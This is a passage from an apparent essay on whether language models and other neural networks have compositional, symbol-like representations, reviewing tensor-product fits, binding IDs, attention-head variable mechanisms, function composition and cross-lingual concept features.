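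"Stability" here is narrower than stability across contexts. It concerns readouts that researchers retrain on other examples, while the network and its vectors stay the same. Each vector depends only on one image, so there is no preceding text to change it. An object still has a kind of context within the image, such as its background, and additivity means that the object's part of the vector stays the same when the background changes.

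### What a sum of concepts leaves out

Uselis and colleagues introduce their question with two pictures, one of a cat on a person and one of a person on a cat. The query "a photo of a person" should match both, even if the network has rarely seen a person on a cat. But a list containing only the concepts "cat" and "person" is the same for both pictures, and so is the sum of the two parts. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their concept spaces leave out spatial relations and which attributes belong to which object.

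A similar limitation affects the linear representation hypothesis, which underlies much of the research on the inside of language models. Zhang and McCoy formalise it as the claim that an activation vector is a sum of vectors for the concepts it encodes:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

This explains why a probe can detect a concept along one direction and why adding a vector can change a model's output. But if the concepts are just the words, the sum loses their order, as it did for John and Mary. Counting John-as-agent and John-as-patient as separate concepts would restore the order, but it would also make them unrelated primitives, which Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to.

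Zhang and McCoy also cite evidence that some concepts take up more than one dimension. Uselis and colleagues found an example in a version of CLIP. As a figure's size changes, the part of the representation for size moves along a nearly straight line, but as the figure rotates, the part for rotation follows a curve in two dimensions. This is compatible with their theorem, which restricts how different concepts relate to each other but places no such limit on the values within one concept.

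### Fitting fillers and roles to a network

Researchers can test whether trained networks bind fillers to roles by fitting a tensor product to the networks' vectors. McCoy and colleagues introduced this method in 2019, applying it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, and to models that represent whole sentences. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) extends it to large language models.

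The researcher decides which fillers and roles each input contains. Training then finds a vector for each filler and each role, a matrix W and a constant vector b, so that

W(f₁⊗r₁ + … + fₙ⊗rₙ) + b

comes as close as possible to the network's own vector. The most informative test is to give the result to the rest of the network in place of the real vector and see whether the output is still correct. Zhang and McCoy call the proportion of correct outputs the substitution accuracy.

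The method can fail, which makes its successes more informative. McCoy and colleagues trained networks to reverse lists of up to six letters. Substitution accuracy for a common type of recurrent network was at least 99.98 per cent in all ten training runs when the roles gave a letter's position from both ends of the list. Roles that counted only from the left fit poorly. Roles defined by a letter's two neighbours also did worse, even though there are 729 of them and only 21 two-ended positions, so the better fit doesn't come from having more adjustable vectors. A fit that ignored order worked well when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, so whether networks keep the order evidently depends on whether the task needs it.

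Zhang and McCoy apply the method to six small recurrent networks, three types trained to copy sequences and the same three types trained to reverse them. Each sequence has six items from a vocabulary of 20. On average, the fits explain 94 per cent of the variance, and substitution accuracy is 99.97 per cent. The lowest R² is 0.83, for a simple recurrent network that reverses sequences. Its substitution accuracy is still 100 per cent, so the network can do the task without the 17 per cent of the variance that the fit leaves unexplained.

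Zhang and McCoy then study English sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The subject and object come from a list of 77 occupations and the verb from a list of five, which gives 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 sentences. The fillers are the nouns and verbs, and the roles are subject, verb and object. Three of the six networks are embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. The other three are language models, for which they use the final layer's vector at the full stop.

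| network | type | variance explained on test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding model | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding model | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding model | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | language model | 0.64 |

These figures are not comparable with the 0.4 to 0.6 for image networks, because Zhang and McCoy fit the original vectors without rescaling their directions.

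### Analogies, probes and patching

A 2013 study found that a network's vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lies close to its vector for "queen". The same arithmetic works for whole sequences. Zhang and McCoy use the vectors of three sequences to calculate where the vector of a fourth should be, then check whether the fourth sequence's actual vector is the closest candidate to that point. For the small recurrent networks, it is the closest in 99.2 per cent of cases. They include the starting sequence among the candidates, which makes the test harder because the result of such arithmetic often remains close to the starting vector.

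The fit can predict these differences from its filler and role vectors. For ModernBERT, swapping one subject for another changes the vectors of different sentences in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.89. The direction calculated from the fit has a cosine of 0.94 with the measured changes. Analogies built this way were at least as accurate as the standard ones.

Zhang and McCoy also derive probes from the fit, without training, by approximately inverting W, unbinding one role, and comparing the result with the filler vectors. For EmbeddingGemma, the derived probe identifies the subject of every test sentence, compared with 99.8 per cent for a trained probe. For ModernBERT, it identifies 90 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for a trained probe. Trained probes also do poorly on some of the recurrent networks. In one that reverses sequences, a trained probe identifies the first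 item only 59 per cent of the time. The network makes no mistakes on the task, so a linear probe can miss information that the rest of the network uses.

Researchers use activation patching to see whether the structure affects behaviour. They replace one activation vector with the vector from the same place in another prompt. For example, a model that reads "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" should continue with "actor". If the researchers patch in a vector from a prompt about a linguist, at a layer and word that carry the subject, the model becomes more likely to write "linguist".

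Zhang and McCoy calculate the replacement from the fitted difference between linguist-as-subject and actor-as-subject instead of running the second prompt. Across all layers and positions, the effects of the calculated and ordinary replacements correlate above 0.999 in all three language models. So whatever the fit misses about the change from actor to linguist has little effect when the model names the subject.

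These successes are limited evidence about binding. In the fits to the language models' full stops, each of the 82 words has a vector of 256 numbers, and each of the three roles has a vector of four. The words' vectors can therefore all be linearly independent, and so can the roles' vectors. If they are, W can map every pair of word and role to any vector. The same equation could then describe a network that had 159 unrelated vectors, one for each noun as subject, each noun as object and each verb, and added the three it needed. Analogies, probes and patching would work on that network too, because they depend on the pairs' vectors being added, however each vector was made.

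### Pairs the fit has not seen

McCoy and colleagues test for this problem by withholding some filler-role pairs while they train the fit. If the network's vector for linguist-as-subject were unrelated to its vector for linguist-as-object, knowing one would not help to predict the other. They checked the test on artificial codes whose structure they knew, and the fit extended to new pairs only when the code combined fillers and roles systematically.

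Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects from the fits to the embedding models. The fits explained an average of 95 per cent of the variance on sentences with at least one withheld noun-role pair, compared with 97 per cent on other test sentences. Treating each withheld noun as an average noun would probably have reduced the figure far more, since the nouns account for most of the differences between these sentences. For the recurrent networks, average substitution accuracy fell to 94 per cent, with one network as low as 82 per cent.

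Zhang and McCoy did not repeat this with language models, but McCoy and colleagues did so with seven. They compared the fits with a strategy that is given the leftover words and puts them in the empty places at random, which is right one time in six when three places are empty. The fits did substantially better in every model, for both lists and sentences. They also did better on five of the six tasks that GPT-OSS performed, all but arithmetic. This is the best evidence here that the networks' representations of the same word in different roles are related, as a language of thought requires.

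However, the withheld pairs were new only to the fit. The networks had been trained without that restriction, so the test shows regularity among combinations that may well have been in their training data. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which networks trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop a compositional code just for the combinations in its training data. If so, its representations could have reusable parts that the network still fails to reuse in new combinations.

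### What one sentence template cannot show

In sentences like "the actor will see the chef", the subject is always the second word and the object always the sixth, so a fit to them can't distinguish a role for subjects from a role for second words. It also can't show whether "actor" keeps the same vector in a passive sentence, a question or a subordinate clause, because the data contain none of these.

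McCoy and colleagues used more varied sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". For these sentences, word positions counted from both ends of the sentence fitted the vectors at the full stop much better than grammatical roles did. The role that Zhang and McCoy label "subject" may therefore be closer to "second word", at least at the full stop.

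The result is different when a language model has to use the grammar. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and English grammar, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. They replaced the model's vectors for the input at every layer. Roles specific to each task, such as an adjective that describes the object, worked better than positions. With these roles, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

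The researchers also edited single roles. When they moved "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", GPT-OSS usually answered as if the sentence had described the economists as polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, including changes of filler, 90 per cent of edits had the intended effect. Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed. The roles found in a language model thus seem to depend on where researchers look and what the model is doing. A test of one template at one full stop could not have shown this.

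### What the unexplained variance may contain

The fits to language models leave 26 to 36 per cent of the variance unexplained. Zhang and McCoy suggest that a full stop's vector is explained less well than an embedding model's output because training didn't directly require it to represent the sentence. The rest of the vector could help predict the next word, which a language model is also doing at that point.

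The unexplained part could also contain the context effects at issue in the dispute about concepts. The fit gives "linguist" the same part as subject whether the linguist teaches or calls someone. If the verb changes the network's representation of the linguist, that change falls in the unexplained part. An R² of 0.64 is compatible with large effects of this kind but doesn't show that there are any.

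McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector at its full stop, and the results bear on what the remainder does. The network reproduced 71 per cent of the varied sentences exactly from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96 per cent from the fitted versions of those vectors, although it had never trained on the fitted versions. The researchers infer that the language model has a symbolic structure but implements it only approximately.

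The remainder clearly interferes with reconstructing the words. It could be noise, but information about the meaning of the whole sentence, or about what is likely to come next, could interfere in the same way. McCoy and colleagues think the deviations may help a network combine systematic structure with the less regular, statistical side of language.

Their fits also leave open the larger question of whether a word's contribution stays the same from one task to another, because for GPT-OSS they trained a separate fit for each task and layer, with its own word vectors. Within one task, a word's contribution was regular enough for the fit to predict it in roles the word had never filled in the training data.

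## How language models attach items to roles and compute with them

A fitted tensor product describes how a single vector can store several words in their roles. But a language model doesn't have to keep everything in one vector, because attention gives it access to the vector of any word it has read. When someone asks about a text, attention can locate the relevant word and copy the answer from its vector. Researchers have changed vectors inside running models and used the effects to work out much of how this happens in simple cases.

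### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. A model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the passage links Bob to Thailand, so the model must store that link in its activations.

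Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model marks the two members of each pair with matching tags, which they call binding IDs. If Alice and France are pair 0 and Bob and Thailand are pair 1, the vectors for Bob and Thailand are

f(Bob) + b(1) and g(Thailand) + c(1).

The tags b(1) and c(1) depend only on the number of the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his. Addition is enough here because the model adds Bob's tag only to Bob's vector and keeps that vector separate from Alice's. By contrast, adding John's vector to Mary's could not show who loves whom.

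To test this, the researchers estimated the difference between the two country tags, c(1) − c(0), by averaging over 500 samples. They added it to the vector for the first country and subtracted it from the vector for the second. If the tags bind each country to a person, the model should now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. The table shows how often a 30-billion-parameter Llama model still answered according to the original passage.

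| tags swapped | question about first person | question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| countries | 0% | 3% |
| names | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, as expected. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The model also reasoned with the altered pairs. In a harder task, a larger Llama model had to work out where a person lives and then use a second list to find that person's favourite colour. Swapping one set of tags reduced its accuracy from 73–79 per cent to 24–28 per cent, and swapping both sets brought it back to at least 71 per cent.

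These tags are largely independent of content, since tags averaged over many passages work for names and countries in a new passage. They also carry over between kinds of passage. In a task with three people and three countries, accuracy was 88 per cent when the researchers replaced the tags with ones estimated from the same task. Tags from sentences about who likes which fruit gave 80 per cent, and tags from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent. Random vectors gave 31 per cent, about the same as guessing.

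When Feng and Steinhardt made the model treat the vectors for the two names as if they had changed places in the text, its answers hardly changed. So the model doesn't find Bob's country by checking which country is nearest. But the tags do encode order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a small set of directions that mainly encode whether an item came first, second or third. Moving a vector along these directions made models pair the entity with a different attribute. Bob's role is therefore closer to "second on the list" than to "resident". *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this reliance on order as a common finding.

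A bare list number can't distinguish where Bob was born from where he lives. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts that give several facts about each person, such as a birthplace and a current home. They found a plane in activation space where one direction tracks the person and another tracks the relation, so each fact has its own cell in a grid. When they moved the vector for "Berlin" across this plane, the model's preference for "Berlin" as the answer was strongest inside the correct cell and weakened with distance from it. Disturbing the vectors in a random plane had little or no effect. The grid is closer to the predicate-argument structure that a language of thought needs, but they define both coordinates by order of introduction, so a cell means something like "second person, second relation".

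Feng and Steinhardt found that, in a multiple-choice task, a model stored each option and its letter together in one place, without a separate tag to connect them.

### Two bindings on one word

The tags work because each item has its own vector. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested sentences that remove this advantage: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." A reader who reaches "food" learns both that Alice prepares it and that Bob consumes it, so the vector there has to carry two bindings at once. When asked what Bob prepares, open-weight models performed near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, but nobody has shown how they do it.

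Bogdan and Lindsey tested what one vector can hold by giving the open model Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits such as patience. Their probe, which could learn several directions for the same trait, found one set of directions for the character whose description the model was reading and another for the character just before. The correlation between the two sets was only 0.11, so the model represents "patient" with different directions in the two roles.

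A tensor product with orthogonal roles would also give the same trait different vehicles in the two roles. But it would make both from the same trait vector, so if patience resembled calm in one role, it would resemble calm equally in the other. The similarities among traits in one role correlated at only 0.34 with those in the other. This counts against the model reusing a single set of trait vectors in both roles, but it isn't conclusive, because a probe's weights also depend on everything else in the vectors.

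The model also uses what it stores about the previous character for only some questions, such as who came after Alice or whether two neighbouring characters have conflicting traits. When asked whether anyone in the story is tall, it uses only the vectors from each character's own description, even though a probe can decode the same trait from the vectors that follow.

### Three ways to find the answer

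Order stops being a reliable guide in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) separated three ways a model might find a word. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They took the vector at the end of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and put it in the same place in the first.

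| mechanism | what the transferred vector specifies | answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| positional | the second pair | jam |
| lexical | whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| reflexive | the word "pie", wherever it is | pie |

To test whether the reflexive mechanism is a way of finding the answer or the finished answer itself, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which doesn't occur in the first. The model did not answer "cod" until they transferred the vector from one layer later. At the earlier layer, the vector evidently held a pointer to a word in the text, which was useless when the text lacked that word.

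In lists of 20 groups with three items each, Gemma 2 2B relied on position almost entirely for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of its answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right one, so the model encoded position there only roughly.

Which mechanism fills the gap depends on the answer's position in its group. Attention only carries information forward from earlier words, so in "Tim loves tea" the vector for "tea" can contain information about Tim, but the vector for "Tim" can't contain information about the tea. The model therefore relies mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer is the last item in its group. When the answer is the first item, as in "Who loves tea?", the model uses the reflexive pointer, and for a middle item it uses both.

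Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = position term, a bell curve centred on the indicated group + lexical term, if i is the group it picks out + reflexive term, if i is the group it picks out.

The bell curve is wider for groups in the middle. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. Exact position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all groups as equally likely. That score slightly understates how well position predicts the model's behavior, since a blurred position without the other two mechanisms scored between 0.69 and 0.84. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

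The positional mechanism works regardless of content but is imprecise. The lexical mechanism gets its precision from content, using Ann's identity as the address of whatever is paired with her. This can still be a general rule, since it works for any name, but two people called Ann would share an address. The tests used only distinct items, so they don't show how a model handles shared addresses. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional mechanism became less precise, especially for groups early in the text.

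### Following a swap

Facts in a text can also change. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave models a text in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the items in Box R and Box S then change places. They asked the models what Box R contains. A model could update its record of the boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or leave the record unchanged and redirect its search when the question comes. In the second case, if the boxes have tags 0, 1 and 2, the model only has to search for tag 1 instead of tag 0, because the sock still has tag 1 from its first mention.

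The evidence favours redirection. If the model had updated its whole record, the vector at the end of the swap sentence should carry the new contents of every box. But replacing that vector affected only one box, while replacing the vector just before the answer had a stronger effect, on all three. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the word's original place in the text. The model can thus answer correctly about any box without representing the new state of all of them.

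Oh and Demberg traced this to particular attention heads. An attention head forms a query vector at one position, compares it with a key vector at each earlier position, and copies information from the positions that match best. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 100 per cent for the full model and 34 per cent for random sets of 38.

One group of these heads acts as a pointer. The researchers changed only these heads' attention, replacing it with their attention from another prompt. When that prompt required the other tag, the score for the object with that tag in the original text rose by 6.79. When the prompt had the same arrangement but a different object, the score for that object rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore pass on the tag, which serves as the role, and almost no information about the object that fills it.

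Different models store the address in different ways. In Gemma 2 9B, changing the tag in the query redirected the search, and changing the query and the keys together cancelled the effect, as expected if the head matches the query against the keys. In two Llama models, the keys carried most of the information and the effects didn't cancel. In all of these tests, the models had to report the outcome of a single swap between boxes with one-letter names, although adding more boxes and a distracting second swap gave consistent results.

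### Variables in abstract patterns

Tags keep particular items apart, but to follow an abstract rule, a model needs something more like a variable, which can stand for any item. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in Llama 3 70B. They used three-word patterns made from random words, so associations between the words could not help. In the pattern ABA the third word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. They gave the model two complete examples and the first two words of a third, and it supplied the correct last word 95 per cent of the time.

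Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head that work in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the third word of an example with the two before it. They pass on mainly the place of the matching word, which marks the third word as an A or a B.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, look back from the end of the prompt at these marks and predict whether an A or a B should come next.
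3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that fills this variable in the unfinished example and copy it.

The researchers tested the variables with pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. "Cat dog cat" follows ABA and "dog cat cat" follows ABB, but both end in "cat". Transferring the output of the abstraction or induction heads from one prompt to the other moved the model towards the other pattern. When the researchers disabled the heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable nearly all of the control heads from the same layers to get the same result.

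The induction heads are largely the same as the heads that earlier researchers found to represent the task a prompt's examples demonstrate (r = 0.82). They overlap little with ordinary induction heads, which continue repeated sequences of words (r = 0.13).

The variables also carry some information about the words themselves. The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads depend mostly on whether a word is an A or a B, but they are also more similar when the word is the same. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The variables also depend on position, since A effectively means "the same as the first word in the example". This is harmless here because the rule itself depends on whether a word matches the first one.

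### What makes a network learn variables

We can't tell from a finished model like Llama 3 70B whether its design or its training produced these heads. For *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained networks from scratch on similar patterns. Each prompt had one complete example and the first two items of another. For instance, the correct answer after A₁ B₁ A₁ A₂ B₂ is A₂. The items were arbitrary tokens. The standard network was a transformer with the 12-layer design of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

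Their main test swaps one role for another. Let e_A be the average vector at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and e_B the average over 1,000 ABB prompts. In a new ABA prompt, the researchers replaced the vector z at that token with

z − e_A + e_B

in every layer at once, each with its own averages. For ABB prompts they did the reverse. The tokens themselves stayed the same. The flip rate is the proportion of prompts for which the network then gave exactly the answer that the other rule requires. A high flip rate on new prompts means that the network represents the rule in the same way whatever tokens express it.

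| what varied | less diverse training | flip rate | more diverse training | flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number of examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| tokens that fill only one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| size of vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| number of rules (100 tokens) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The network trained on 200 examples memorised them and failed on new prompts. If half the tokens appear only as A during training and the other half only as B, a network can ignore the pattern and remember which half the third token belongs to. Networks trained this way got nearly every ordinary test prompt right, but those with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the tokens changed roles, so they had not been using the rule.

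With a much larger vocabulary, networks passed the reversed test even if every token had filled only one role in training. Remembering the roles of 100 tokens is easy, but with thousands of tokens it is probably simpler to learn to compare them. Fixed roles therefore seem to do harm mainly when memorising is easy. Consistent with this, with 50 tokens, the 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0 per cent when it first mastered the task, while a tiny two-layer network, which had less capacity for shortcuts, had 96 per cent. The larger network's flip rate also rose, but only after much more training. The comparison between two rules and ten is less well controlled, because the ten rules used longer patterns.

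Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that might make variables easier to learn. One version no longer shared weights between positions in its feedforward layers, and another used the same vectors as queries, keys and values. Both reached a flip rate of 100 per cent. A third replaced the dot product in attention with a small learned network and reached about 90 per cent. They also trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention. It reached 100 per cent in all five runs, but took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

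A second task required the networks to pair entities with attributes, as in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments. Swapping the tags changed the answer every time in both a transformer and a multilayer perceptron. In networks for which each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, swapping the tags changed the answer 44 per cent of the time.

The networks are small, and the flip rate in the main task concerns a single two-way distinction, which is much less than a language of thought. The transformers developed abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. They kept the last two tokens in separate subspaces, one for each role, and rotated these subspaces when the rule required it. It is unknown how the multilayer perceptron represents the rule.

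Even so, the results bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that a network's architecture doesn't make systematicity necessary. They were right about the architecture, since the same transformer ends up with or without the variable depending on its training data. But architectures as different as a transformer and a multilayer perceptron all acquired the variable from sufficiently varied data. This begins the account of development that Chalmers thought connectionists lacked in 1993, and I think an explanation of systematicity is more likely to come from development than from architecture. Such an explanation would depend on varied experience, so if people turned out to be just as systematic after narrow experience, data diversity could not explain their systematicity.

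Yang and colleagues think results like these partly support both sides. Contrary to what some Classical theorists have claimed, networks apparently don't need innate symbols, but they may have to develop their own symbols to reason abstractly.

### Working in steps or going straight to the answer

A model may have reusable parts but not use them. To give the birth year of a film's director, a model could first identify the director and then recall the year. The answer is g(f(x)), where f maps a film to its director and g maps a person to their birth year. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) investigated whether models compute f(x) as an intermediate step.

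A model that can do each step of a task can't always combine them. A 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed on 20 to 100 per cent of the combinations whose separate steps it got right, depending on the task. Across four tasks, this failure rate fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 per cent in the largest. For o4-mini, an OpenAI model that can reason at length before it answers, the rate was 18 per cent.

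When Llama did succeed, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to see how. It applies the model's final step, which scores every possible next word, to vectors from earlier layers. If a model works in steps when asked for the Spanish word for the opposite of "bogus", "authentic" should appear among its top words in an earlier layer than "auténtico". The antonym tasks generally showed this pattern. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the year emerged without any sign of the director. The result was clear-cut in 82 per cent of examples, where the intermediate answer either ranked first or second among all words at some layer or never entered the top ten.

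Signs of an intermediate step were weaker in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's initial vector brought it closer to the vector for the answer (r² = 0.65). They were only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats a relation as a single unit if training has given the relation a good representation, and works in steps otherwise. But a fixed vector might fit the film task well just because the vectors for birth years are all alike.

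The logit lens can miss an intermediate answer that a model stores in another form, but a second decoding method gave similar results. An intervention also supports the difference between the two routes. The researchers took a vector from a prompt asking for the German opposite of one word, at the point where the English opposite was most visible. They put it into a prompt asking for the Spanish opposite of another word. This raised the score of the first word's opposite in Spanish, so the model had reused the English opposite for a different translation. It also raised the score of the first word's opposite in German, which suggests that the vector carried something about the German task too.

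The direct route is more like the phrase book in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Learning to go straight from a film to its director's birth year doesn't help a model give the director's nationality. Working in steps should therefore make it easier to combine familiar functions in new ways, but Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test this.

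## What stays fixed and what shifts when the context changes

Khandelwal and Pavlick moved an antonym between prompts, which tested only whether it stayed intact when the language of the answer changed. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires parts that keep roughly the same vehicle, content and effects through larger changes, such as a text in another language, a different form of task, or a long preceding conversation.

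### One idea in three languages

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) concludes that Claude sometimes thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages, and that this suggests "a kind of universal 'language of thought'". The paper describes the model's activity in terms of features, which are patterns from a long list learned by a second network. The network learns them so that a few at a time add up to roughly the model's activity.

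Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active and activated features for largeness. Other features then produced a word in the right language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was answering. They had to set the synonym features to six times their usual strength, so the edit put the model in a state it would not normally reach.

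They also compared whole paragraphs with their translations, dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If an English paragraph and its French translation each activated 100 features, with 40 in common, the overlap would be 40/160, or 25 per cent. Features were most independent of language in the middle layers. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

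This is good evidence for reusable parts, but the overlap can't show that the parts have a syntax. It counts features that are active anywhere in the paragraph, so it doesn't capture who loves whom. The edited prompts give better evidence of structure, because the researchers could change the operation separately from the word it applied to. But each prompt had only one operation and one word, so the test couldn't show whether the model keeps track of which operation applies to which word. Anthropic also cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

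The amount of feature sharing between languages depends on context. Preliminary results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) show that the features active on English and French versions of a paragraph usually overlap more in the last sentence than in the first. For unrelated sentences the pattern is reversed, so features that respond to any late sentence can't explain the increase. The researchers think the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads.

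Other evidence on whether languages share concepts is mixed. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* identifies a small set of parameters that models need in every language, since deactivating these parameters harms performance in all languages. Shared concepts would explain this, but so would anything else that every language requires, such as tracking word order. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) cites earlier findings that some grammatical features are universal, while the processing of words and meanings appears more specific to each language. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, point out that a model can answer a question in several steps in English but fail the same question in another language, so either the question sometimes fails to activate the shared concepts or some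 later steps depend on the language.

### One edit, several questions

Two prompts can activate the same feature without using it in the same way, so a more direct test is to make one edit and see whether different processes respond to it appropriately. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes such a test. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later. When they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language, continent and currency, Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

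Four processes evidently used the same part of the representation to identify the same country. If the model had stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit should have changed at most one answer.

Another edit showed that some processes don't use the shared part. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model therefore represents the language of the passage in at least two ways. Patterns of the kind the researchers edited make up less than a tenth of its activity. Their method also detects only patterns linked to single words, so it would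 miss constituents that don't correspond to a single word.

### Opposites as open questions and as multiple choice

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model can answer "dirty", so it must have picked up the relation from the examples. Earlier researchers found that adding up the outputs of certain attention heads gives a vector that encodes the task, called a function vector. When they insert the function vector for opposites into a prompt with no examples, such as "fast:", the model outputs "slow". This result alone doesn't establish that the vector is the model's concept of an opposite.

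Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested this with a strict definition of what it would take. A network f represents a concept invariantly if

f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every input x that expresses the concept and every change t that preserves it, such as a change of language or format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), the same researchers studied seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and plurals. Each appeared as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They tested two Llama models and two Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

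They selected attention heads in two ways. To find heads that drive the answer, they gave a model scrambled examples, such as "house → cold, eagle → small", inserted one head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer increased. The heads that increased it most make up the function vector. To find heads that represent the relation stably, they compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts and kept the heads whose outputs were most reliably alike when two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. The sum of these heads' outputs is the concept vector.

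The top 20 heads on the two lists shared between zero and four heads, depending on the model. The function vectors for a relation in open questions and in multiple choice were nearly orthogonal, whereas the concept vectors grouped mainly by relation.

The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B an ambiguous prompt that contained examples of opposites, then examples of translation into French, and ended with the word "salty". Without intervention, the model assigned a probability of 49 per cent to the start of the French word for "salty" and 2 per cent to "sweet". The table shows which output's probability rose most, in percentage points, when the researchers added a vector for opposites.

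| source of the vector | function vector | concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| open questions in French | "su", the start of "sucré", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The bracket comes from the multiple-choice format, in which each answer is a letter in brackets. So the function vector encodes the form of the expected answer as well as the relation.

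Vectors that look very different can still share a component, as the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can do. A function vector might likewise combine a small constant component for the relation with a large one for the format. Subtracting each format's average before comparing the vectors would be a fairer test of whether they share a component for the relation.

The stability of the concept vectors is less surprising because the researchers selected the heads for being stable across these formats. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) also found no stable vector for the relations "previous" and "next". The representations instead reflected familiar lists, such as the days of the week, or whether the items were words or letters.

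Concept vectors also had less influence. They could strengthen a relation already in the prompt, but had almost no effect on a prompt without examples. Sometimes the concept vector was right even though the model gave the wrong answer. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads behind the concept vector may detect the task while the function heads carry it out, or that they may be a backup.

A backup representation that has no influence on the model's processing would not be enough for a language of thought, however stable it was. Finding stability in one set of attention heads and influence in another doesn't show that any part of the model has both, unless the first set passes its information to the second.

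### Context that builds up along a text

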